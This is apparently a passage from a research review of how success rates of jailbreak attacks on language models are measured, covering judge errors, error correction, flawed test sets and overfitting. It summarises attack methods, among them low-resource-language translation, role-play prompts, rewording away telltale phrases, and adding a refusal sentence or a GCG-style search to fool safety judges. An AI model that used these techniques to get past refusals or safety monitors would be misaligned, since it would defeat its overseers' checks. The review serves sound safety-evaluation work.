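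Older attacks may also need a newer attacker model and advice from the people who developed them. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting each attack to their filter and reported the best. When their early versions of PRS proved weak, they also discussed the attack with its developers. Under the filter, PRS averaged 82% across ten models, while GCG, the next best, averaged 24%. Uneven help could have widened that gap, but PRS already led by 89% to 28% before the team added the filter, so the advice probably accounts for little of its lead.

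## How much of the result depends on the judge?

Two researchers who give an attack the same budget can still report very different success rates if they label the responses differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into Zulu, Hmong, Guarani and Scots Gaelic, which are rare in training data, and translates the responses back into English. They tried 50 requests on each of three models, for 150 cases. A search for stock refusal phrases, which counted any response without one as a success, gave 144 successes (96.0%). A trained classifier classified 94 responses as successes (62.7%), and a language model that scored the responses with a rubric found four (2.7%). Of the eight attacks in the study, this one ranked first under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the rubric.

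The team then read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. A restated request contains no refusal, so the phrase search counts it as a successful attack even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

### Kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers and found four main kinds of judge: refusal keywords, classifiers, prompted language models and people.

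A keyword judge counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This takes almost no compute and is easy to repeat, but papers use different lists. The list in the paper that introduced GCG leaves out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words could count as a success. Ran and colleagues think keyword judges have stayed popular partly because well-known attacks used them and later researchers wanted comparable numbers.

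A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories. Some classifiers come from content-moderation services and detect hateful, sexual or violent text without using the original request. These classifiers can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language. Others, such as the HarmBench classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained, take both the request and the response as input.

A prompted language model is a general chat model with instructions for judging. The instructions may be a single question about whether a text is harmful, or a rubric that splits the decision into parts and gives a rule for combining them.

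Researchers usually check other kinds of judge against human judges, but people are slow, expensive and fallible. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may believe a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 51% used a classifier, 46% used a prompted language model, 18% used keywords and 17% used people, with some papers using more than one kind of judge.

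### What should count as success?

Only five of those 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. In many papers, then, the choice of judge also determines what counts as harm.

Researchers use at least three definitions of success: the model did not refuse, the response violated a policy, or the response gave usable help. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. This response is a success under the first definition but a failure under the third, because it wouldn't help someone deceive people. Under the second, the result depends on what the policy says about misinformation. Two judges could therefore disagree about the response without either making a mistake. In the same tests,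 a moderation service flagged a refusal because it mentioned bombs, which is an error under any of the three definitions.

The best definition of success depends on the threat model and the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a crime may need to be accurate to be useful, whereas a harassing message can do harm simply by existing. Researchers disagree about whether to count harmful instructions that would not work. Wan and colleagues counted them as successes for requests about weapons or hacking. A developer who wants to know whether safety training withstood the attack would probably do the same, but someone estimating the danger to the public might not.

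*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made an influential argument for counting a jailbreak as successful only if the response gives usable help. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded on GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed the beginning of a response that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full responses contained no usable information about explosives. The "empty jailbreaks" in the title are apparent successes of this kind.

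Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 requests and a rubric for a language model. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$
\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}
$$

A response that does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating for both.

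To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated the median as the truth. On average, keyword matching scored responses 0.48 higher than people did, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them 0.16 lower. The rubric and the HarmBench classifier were each within 0.02 of the human ratings on average.

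Keyword matching also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so people tended to give low ratings to the attacks it rated highly. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for the rubric and 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier.

One explanation is that attacks that overcome a model's refusals often make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so differences in its scores reflected the quality of its answers rather than its willingness to respond. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions. PAIR and persuasion were exceptions that produced useful answers, but the tendency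 explains how a judge that only checks for refusals can rank attacks almost backwards.

### How judge errors change the rate

Once researchers have settled on a definition, the judge may still misapply it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels as successes. Suppose the attack makes one attempt per request, and a share *a* of the responses are truly harmful. The judge correctly labels a share TPR of these as successes, which adds TPR × *a* to the measured rate. The remaining 1 − *a* are harmless, but the judge labels a share FPR of them as successes too. The expected success rate is therefore

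$$
\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)
$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally safe models look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. In their example, both models give harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

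| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

On model A, the judge wrongly labels more responses harmless than harmful, so the measured success rate is too low. On model B, it makes more of the opposite error, so the measured rate is too high. Testing more requests would not correct the resulting false difference between the models, and would make it look more certain.

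Real judges also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares its three-part automated judge with 600 human labels. The false positive rate was 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model. The judge missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so an attack that worked equally well in both fields would look weaker in biology.

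### Correcting a measured rate

If a researcher knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for *a* gives a corrected rate:

$$
\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}
$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates their error rates from a calibration set of human-labeled responses.

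In the two-model example, the correction gives 50% for both model A, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and model B, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. But this requires separate error rates for each model. If a researcher instead pools equal numbers of labels from both, the TPR is 83% and the FPR is 23%. The corrected rates are then about 38% for A and 62% for B, so the correction widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing calibration data across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

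The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. If they differ by 10 points, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If they are equal, the judge's labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the TPR to be above the FPR for the correction to be used.

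A measured rate below the FPR gives a negative corrected rate, which is meaningless for a proportion, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. This could easily happen with jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its combination of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a perfectly safe model would have an expected measured success rate of about 38%. A model with a measured rate of 30% would have a corrected rate of −17%, probably because the judges flagged a smaller share of its safe responses than of those in the calibration set.

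The benchmark's developers warn against treating its rates as precise estimates, but they consider the judges stable enough to grade systems against a fixed reference. This comparison cancels errors that affect both systems equally, so it would not help with models A and B, where the judge's errors differ.

A measured rate of zero can be just as hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, argues that without independent human labels, a judge's report of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. The judge might be unable to recognize a failure.

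### False successes add up over attempts

All of this concerns one attempt per request. Over repeated attempts, false successes accumulate in the same way as real ones. If the judge's false positive rate is *f* and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* harmless responses is

$$
1-(1-f)^K
$$

If a judge labels 2% of harmless responses as harmful, the chance of at least one false positive on a request is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and more than 99.9% for 392. An attack that never produced a harmful response could therefore have a best-of-50 success rate of 64%. The rate would be lower if the judge's mistakes clustered on a few requests.

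Correcting a best-of-50 rate therefore requires error rates for whole sets of 50 responses. In this example, the false positive rate for a set is 64%, so the denominator in the correction (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is at most 0.36. Researchers could instead have people check every response that the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N. This removes the false successes but doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

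*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in real attacks. The team ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, used a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged responses. The paper reports 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so 78% of the labeled responses were false successes. (It swaps the percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share, but its statement that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased fits the counts.) In one comparison on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the team corrected for false successes.

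### How accurate are the judges that researchers use?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. It measured precision, the share of responses judged successful that really are, and recall, or the true positive rate. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of responses that each judge would count as successes.

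| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Human raters judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The classifier found nearly all of these but also flagged some harmless ones, while the prompted models missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful responses.

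This doesn't show that prompted models are worse judges in general. The three tested were small, and Gao gave them all the same untuned instructions. HarmBench's developers had also built this set of responses to validate their own classifier.

Gao also found that the prompted models were easy to mislead. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful response made them reverse a correct verdict 39% to 88% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the classifier. If a target model apologizes and then complies, judges like these could make it look much safer than it is. A different method, a GCG-style search, reversed 21 of 30 of the classifier's verdicts.

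Gao recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering 53% to 44%. But it corrects only for false successes, not missed ones, so the rate measured with Qwen2.5-7B stays at 8%, which is just as misleading as before. Precision also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If only 5% were harmful and the classifier's TPR and FPR stayed the same, the measured rate would be 20%. Multiplying by the old precision would give 17%, more than three times the true rate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

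Mu (2026) found in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a larger model with more structured instructions can do better. Mu compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the five methods that need a language model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one, was the most accurate method on both sets. The table shows four of the six methods.

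| Method | Accuracy, 400 mixed responses | Accuracy, 330 non-refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 88.3% | – |
| JailbreakBench, single verdict | – | 85.5% |

JADES's developers assembled the 400 mixed responses themselves, so the set may reflect their assumptions about what counts as success. The 330 non-refusals came from the developers of a rival method, which makes JADES's lead on that set more convincing.

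Accuracy is a poor guide on the second set because only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be 78% accurate. Mu reports a precision of 64.7% for the JailbreakBench method, which implies that it flagged about 85 responses as successes, about 30 of them wrongly. It also missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the method would report a success rate of about 26%, close to the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

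Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance, a much bleaker result than Mu's. The results probably differ because Schwinn and colleagues tested judges only on responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to label, and kept the harmless responses most likely to fool a judge. Their result shows how unreliable judges can be on hard cases, which matter most for an attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful. But it does not measure accuracy over all of an attack's responses, and without labels for the unflagged ones, it cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

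Judge errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Wan and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 520 AdvBench requests each, and applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers labeled all the responses by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is not a statistically significant difference. Six judges also put the models within a point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which was safer:

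| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that produced fake news or fake reviews. The moderation service wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

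The result also depends on the score at which a response counts as a success. One judge in the study rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5, as Zeng and colleagues had done in their persuasion paper, gave 1.3%.

Large differences between attacks are less vulnerable to these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits a model's internal activations to suppress refusals. All eight judges rated it far above GCG, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

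### Random verdicts

A judge that is itself a language model may give a different verdict when it reads the same response again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied this with four attacks, five target models and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that writes its verdict as text. They proposed a metric called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all *k* verdicts are "harmful". If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability *v*, the chance of passing is

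$$
v^k
$$

A borderline response with *v* = 0.5 passes a single check half the time and all ten checks about 0.1% of the time. In the experiments, going from one check to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the attacks. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

Requiring unanimity also throws out real successes. A clearly harmful response that the judge recognizes 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing all ten checks. A majority vote would keep nearly all such responses and still reduce the effect of randomness. Neither rule corrects a systematic mistake, such as a judge always mistaking a certain joke for fake news.

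The paper gives opposite accounts of how the judge's temperature affects the success rate. According to its summary of contributions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to its results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points. For example, when a success required ten harmful verdicts, the rate for an attack called Crescendo fell from 86% to 32%. The results section's account is more plausible, because more random verdicts make ten harmful ones in a row less likely. Even with *v* = 0.9, the chance is only 35%.

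The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test set was very small. The main text mentions ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten percentage points. However, the confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated as if there were 1,000 prompts.

Monteuuis and colleagues also apply their rule when generating attacks, keeping a jailbreak prompt only if it works several times in a row. They argue that ordinary success rates are inflated because they include prompts that worked once by luck. Whether this is inflation depends on the threat model, since one success is enough for someone who wants a single harmful answer but not for someone who wants to share a reliable prompt. A success that comes only from randomness in the judge's verdict helps neither attacker.

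The simplest remedy is to run the judge at a temperature of 0. In the experiments, judging a response ten times at this setting gave the same result as judging it once. Commercial models may still vary. When the team sent 20 harmless prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times each at temperature 0, the responses matched exactly only 58.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Different wording doesn't necessarily change a verdict, but researchers who use such models as judges would need to check whether it does.

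### Judges that guide attacks

Many attacks use a judge during the search to choose among responses or decide how to revise a prompt. If the same judge also assigns the final labels, the search will favor responses that the judge mislabels as harmful. This can happen unintentionally, because the search can't distinguish these responses from real successes.

Suppose an attack generates 50 harmless responses to each request, and a judge with a 2% false positive rate flags any it classifies as harmful. It will flag at least one response for 64% of requests. If the same judge then scores the attack, it repeats its errors and the measured success rate is 64%. If a different judge with the same false positive rate and independent errors checks one flagged response per request, the rate falls to about 1.3%. But if the second judge also misclassifies half of the flagged responses, the rate is still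 32%.

Judges share weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues found that on responses where every other judge was wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. They also found behaviors on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. A second judge is therefore a better check if it uses a different method, and people should still label a sample of its verdicts. That sample should come from the responses that the search selected, since these contain more of the judge's mistakes than a random sample would.

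*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, follows much of this advice. It uses one judge to build its test cases and another for final scoring, and its authors checked samples of both judges' labels by hand. They agreed with 94% of the first judge's labels and 98% of the second's, and every error they found was a false success.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend separate judges, but disclose that they could not fully follow this advice. The model behind their rubric also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. Persuasion had the highest average rate under the rubric, at 53%, but only 7% under the classifier, which could be a sign of bias toward attacks that use the same model. But PAIR's rate was lower under the rubric (21%) than under the classifier (46%). Without human labels, the study can't show how much the overlap affected the results.

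Fuzzing has a similar problem when researchers count crashes instead of bugs. AFL uses the branches that an input reaches both to guide its search and to decide which crashes are "unique". Klees and colleagues avoided this circularity by tracing 57,142 crashing inputs to the bug fixes that stopped the crashes, because the search had not used those fixes. Jailbreak researchers can use human labels in the same way, but these are weaker ground truth because two careful people can disagree about whether the same response is harmful.

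## How does the choice of test requests change the result?

Human labels can show whether a response fulfilled a request, but not whether the request belonged in the test. If a researcher includes a harmless question in a set of harmful ones, a model that answers it will look unsafe, even if the judge correctly decides that the model complied.

### The common test sets

Most jailbreak papers borrow their requests from a few public sets.

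| Test set | Harmful requests | Origin |
|---|---:|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | GCG's developers, partly using language models |
| AdvBench subset | 50 | Later researchers' selection from AdvBench |
| HarmBench | 400 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Partly new, partly from earlier sets |

JailbreakBench also has 100 harmless requests, as *Behind the Mask* (2025) notes. They cover similar topics to the harmful ones, so researchers can check whether a model refuses too often. *TwinBreak* (2025) describes HarmBench as an improved version of AdvBench with less repetition, and says that JailbreakBench draws partly on HarmBench.

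AdvBench's best-known fault is that many of its requests ask for the same thing. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, counted 24 requests about bombs. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. More than 45% of AdvBench requests scored at least 0.95 against some other request, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unlike all the others, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. That comparison probably exaggerates the fault, because one-line commands naturally resemble each other more than math problems do. HarmBench had far fewer near-duplicates than AdvBench, at 16% using the 0.85 threshold.

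Near-duplicate requests give some goals extra weight and make a test set look larger than it is. *FUSE* (2026), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, found that its 200 questions amounted to 162 distinct ones. Error bars that treated all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

Researchers still used all these sets in 2026. In November, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) called the 50-request AdvBench subset the most common benchmark for attacks without access to the target model's internals. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT in October, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used HarmBench and JailbreakBench in June.

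Two papers that name the same test set may have used different requests from it. Recent papers have used 80, 100, 159, 200 or 400 requests from HarmBench, and *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) used 79 from JailbreakBench. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them. Beyer and colleagues accept that small subsets save computation, but argue that later researchers then have to rerun every older attack on their own subset. They also consider even the full public sets, which mostly have 100 to 500 requests, too small for reliable comparisons.

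### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues built their own set of test requests to compare 17 attacks on a wider range of misuse than AdvBench covers. In a random sample of 100 AdvBench requests, they had found 27 about illegal activities and only one about politics. They merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories and collected ten questions for each, some from older sets and some written by a language model. Two people checked that each question violated the policy for its category.

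Yet the models often answered these questions without any attack. In the 2025 version of the study, which covers nine models, the success rate for unmodified questions ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna. The rate varied far more by category, from an average of 3% for illegal activities to 94% for failing to disclose the use of AI.

Chouldechova and colleagues suspected the questions were the problem. One question in the adult content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared the ten questions about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Two were clearly allowed and seven were borderline. Answering the remaining question, about targeting undecided voters, would clearly violate the policy, and Llama 3 refused it.

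Many of the borderline questions are about whether the model *can* help with a campaign, and they don't name a candidate or an issue. A reply of "yes" with a request for details contains no campaign material.

Chu and colleagues had already attributed the high rates to gaps in safety training instead, perhaps because human raters paid less attention to categories that seemed less harmful, or because companies had accepted some violations to keep their models useful. They judged whether each question itself broke the policy, regardless of the model's reply.

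The audit is more convincing on the political questions because it explains each verdict and examines Llama 3's answers. However, its detailed review covers only ten of the 160 questions, so it doesn't show how many of the rest are harmless. The merged policy is also a problem, because Chu and colleagues' own table lists only OpenAI and Microsoft as explicitly restricting political activities, so an answer from a Meta model might break no stated Meta rule. They do advise readers to select the results relevant to their own use.

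Questions that models readily answer have a large effect on the overall rate. Chu and colleagues name six categories of such questions, which contain 60 of the 160 questions. Unmodified questions succeeded about 85% of the time in those six categories and 15% in the other ten. Leaving out the six would lower the overall success rate of unmodified questions from about 41% to 15%.

Easy questions can also make an attack look worse than no attack. On Llama 3.1, unmodified questions succeeded 39% of the time, while the 17 attacks averaged 26%. The model answered all ten questions about AI disclosure when Chu and colleagues asked directly, but none when they used AIM, a well-known role-play prompt. They suggest that the model had learned to recognize such prompts and refused them regardless of the question. The attack had no refusals to overcome on these ten questions, so the test measured how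 the model reacted to the role-play.

Requests can also be too obviously harmful. Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, argue that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse phrases such as "without getting caught", which real criminals would avoid. They reworded the requests to remove such phrases while trying to keep the harmful aim. Across ten models, the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

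This is good evidence that models' refusals depend heavily on wording, but weaker evidence about how criminals write, since the rewording is itself a jailbreak. The rewording also moves real people and institutions into invented settings such as a game, which could make some answers less useful for causing harm.

### The mix of categories

An overall success rate is an average of the rates in each category, weighted by the number of requests. If a share *w*<sub>c</sub> of the requests belongs to category *c*, then

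$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_{c} w_c\,\mathrm{ASR}_c
$$

Changing the share of test questions from each category can change which attack appears stronger. On Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues tested LAA, which searches for improvements to a ready-made jailbreak prompt, and a simpler attack that translates questions into Zulu. LAA succeeded on all the political questions and none of those about terrorism. Translation succeeded 40% of the time in both categories. With equal numbers of questions from the two categories, LAA leads 50% to 40%. If political questions make up 30% of the set, translation leads 40% to 30%.

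Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 has extra safeguards that react to particular English phrases about terrorism. LAA's prompts keep these phrases because they include the original question, whereas translation removes them. LAA leads in the evenly mixed set only because of political questions, 90% of which Llama 3.1 answered without any attack.

Categories also differ in how much computation an attacker needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran JailBroken, the attack that picks templates at random, on a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. Reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

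This gap may reflect differences in how difficult the requests are rather than better protection against harassment. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test sets aren't designed to match difficulty across categories, so one category may contain the equivalent of beginners' questions and another the equivalent of graduate exam questions. Comparing two models on the same requests avoids this problem. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this, they found that the extra safety training made JailBroken less efficient overall but more efficient for cybercrime and illegal activities. A test set with mostly cybercrime requests could therefore make the training look harmful.

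A different test set doesn't always change the ranking. Ehghaghi and colleagues ranked their models on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the rank correlation was at least 0.91 on every measure. But the two sets have related origins, and these rankings were of models, while the LAA and translation example compares attacks.

### Selection and overfitting

Researchers often have good reasons to drop some requests, but selecting requests by how a model responds can bias the result. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) kept only requests that a safety-trained model refused and its untrained version answered. That suits the paper's purpose of finding the parts of a network responsible for refusals, but it would bias a test of an attack. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 requests half the time, and a researcher keeps the 50 or so that it refused on one trial. If the researcher sends these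 again unchanged, the model will answer about half of them, so an attack that did nothing would seem to have raised the success rate from 0% to about 50%.

The same selection rule can also select different requests at different times. *OTTER* (2026) tested an attack on the 457 of 520 AdvBench requests that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful. Earlier versions of the service had flagged far fewer, so applying the rule earlier would have produced a smaller test set.

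Overfitting happens when a researcher tunes an attack on the requests used to score it. Suppose a researcher writes 36 jailbreak templates, each of which would work on 20% of all harmful requests, and tests them all on the same 50 requests. If the templates' results are independent, the best one will succeed on about 33% of the 50 by luck alone. Its expected rate on new requests would still be 20%.

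Chouldechova and colleagues note that the GPTFuzzer paper reports the success rate of its best template on the same questions the researchers used to develop the templates. This overlap is acceptable for an attack like GCG, which can search for a new suffix for each request because the attacker knows which request they want answered. But to show that one template works on harmful requests in general, researchers need to test it on new requests.

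Developers can overfit too, by training models to refuse the public requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench and reported success rates on other sets. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) trained a model on AdvBench and tested it on JailbreakBench and a third set. Using separate sets is better than testing on the training requests, but Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench among the sets that derive from AdvBench and HarmBench. A model trained on one of these sets may therefore have seen requests much like those in another. Fuzzing researchers had a similar worry about tools tuned to FuzzBench.

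Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this in ten filters that block harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the prompts from public sets correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of another filter, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some of the filters had been trained on the public prompts.

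That may be true, but the new prompts also differed in kind. Many disguised the request as business or academic work, which could make them harder for any filter to catch. A cleaner test would compare the public prompts with new ones written to the same specification, so the main difference would be whether the developers could have seen them.

### One weakness counted many times

If one template succeeds on 200 requests, the success rate counts 200 successes, even though all of them may come from a single weakness, such as a tendency to follow the rules of a fictional character. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a tester who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, could use it to complete every request in the test. Klees and colleagues found the same problem in fuzzing, where thousands of crashing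 inputs triggered the same few bugs.

Each of the 200 successes gives an attacker a different piece of harmful help, but a developer deciding what to repair would also want to know how many weaknesses there are. One could count attacks instead of successes, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks using eight harmful questions. An attack counted as one "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them, with each answer scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's. This stops a broad attack from counting eight times, but two testers who find slightly different versions of the same trick could still add two vulnerabilities to the total.

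Another approach is to group successes by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the conversations from a red-teaming competition into seven families. Role-play and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoded or disguised text to 17.2% for a family the paper calls data poisoning. A separate group covered people who succeeded by simply asking.

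*AutoPI* (2026) turns this kind of grouping into a score. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its coverage score is the number of different techniques that appear in an attack's successes. It also measures how much the successes differ from each other. If *A* and *B* are the sets of techniques in two successful injections, their Jaccard distance is

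$$
1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}
$$

For example, if one injection uses flattery and urgency and another uses urgency and encoding, they share one of three techniques, so the distance is 2/3. The average over all pairs is 0 if every success uses the same techniques and 1 if no two successes share a technique.

*AutoPI* built its own attack from the same list of techniques that it used for scoring, which could favor that attack. To reduce this risk, it labeled the techniques visible in each injection, regardless of what the attacker had intended. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes, so the paper compared attacks at equal numbers of successes.

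*Dataset Featurization* (2025) instead gives credit for finding several different jailbreaks for the same request. It calculates the share of requests for which an attack finds at least one successful jailbreak, then at least two, and so on up to *n*, and averages these shares. With *n* = 5, an attack that finds exactly one jailbreak for every request scores 20%, although its ordinary success rate is 100%.

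These measures describe how attacks differ but don't identify why an attack succeeds. Role-play and flattery might exploit the same weakness in a model's training, while two role-play prompts might exploit different ones. Similarly, when researchers use stack hashing to group crashes, it can separate crashes caused by the same bug and group crashes caused by different bugs, as *FirmReBugger* also points out.

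The most reliable method in fuzzing is to fix a bug and see which crashes stop. Chu and colleagues' tests of defenses come close to this. Adding Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, lowered LAA's average success rate from 87% to 0%. It also stopped AIM and AutoDAN completely, but lowered TAP's rate only from 65% to 59%. The attacks it stopped all used or built on handwritten jailbreak prompts, which TAP does not need.

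By the fuzzing rule, LAA, AIM and AutoDAN would count as exploiting the same bug. But Prompt Guard blocks prompts before they reach the target model, so the model is no less vulnerable. The result shows that these attacks are easy to recognize in the same way, which is useful to a developer but does little to explain why they work.

A closer equivalent would be to train the target model to refuse one group of successful prompts, then see which other attacks stop working. If training against either of two groups always stopped both, that would suggest a shared weakness. Even this would be less clear than a bug fix, because training can change many behaviors at once. The model might have become more likely to refuse everything, so the developer would also have to check that it still answered harmless requests.

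For now, the best way to define a "distinct weakness" depends on why a team is counting them. A team choosing which prompts to block can count recognizable techniques, but a team retraining the model needs evidence about which failures the same change would fix.

### What a defensible test set needs

A researcher must first say which population the requests represent. One option is the harmful requests that people send to a deployed model. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the frequencies in real use then provide the weights, and that comparisons between categories make sense. Another option is the things a developer most wants to prevent, in which case a rare request about biological weapons might deserve more weight than a common one about pirated films. Either choice would settle how to weight politics and terrorism in the comparison of LAA and translation.

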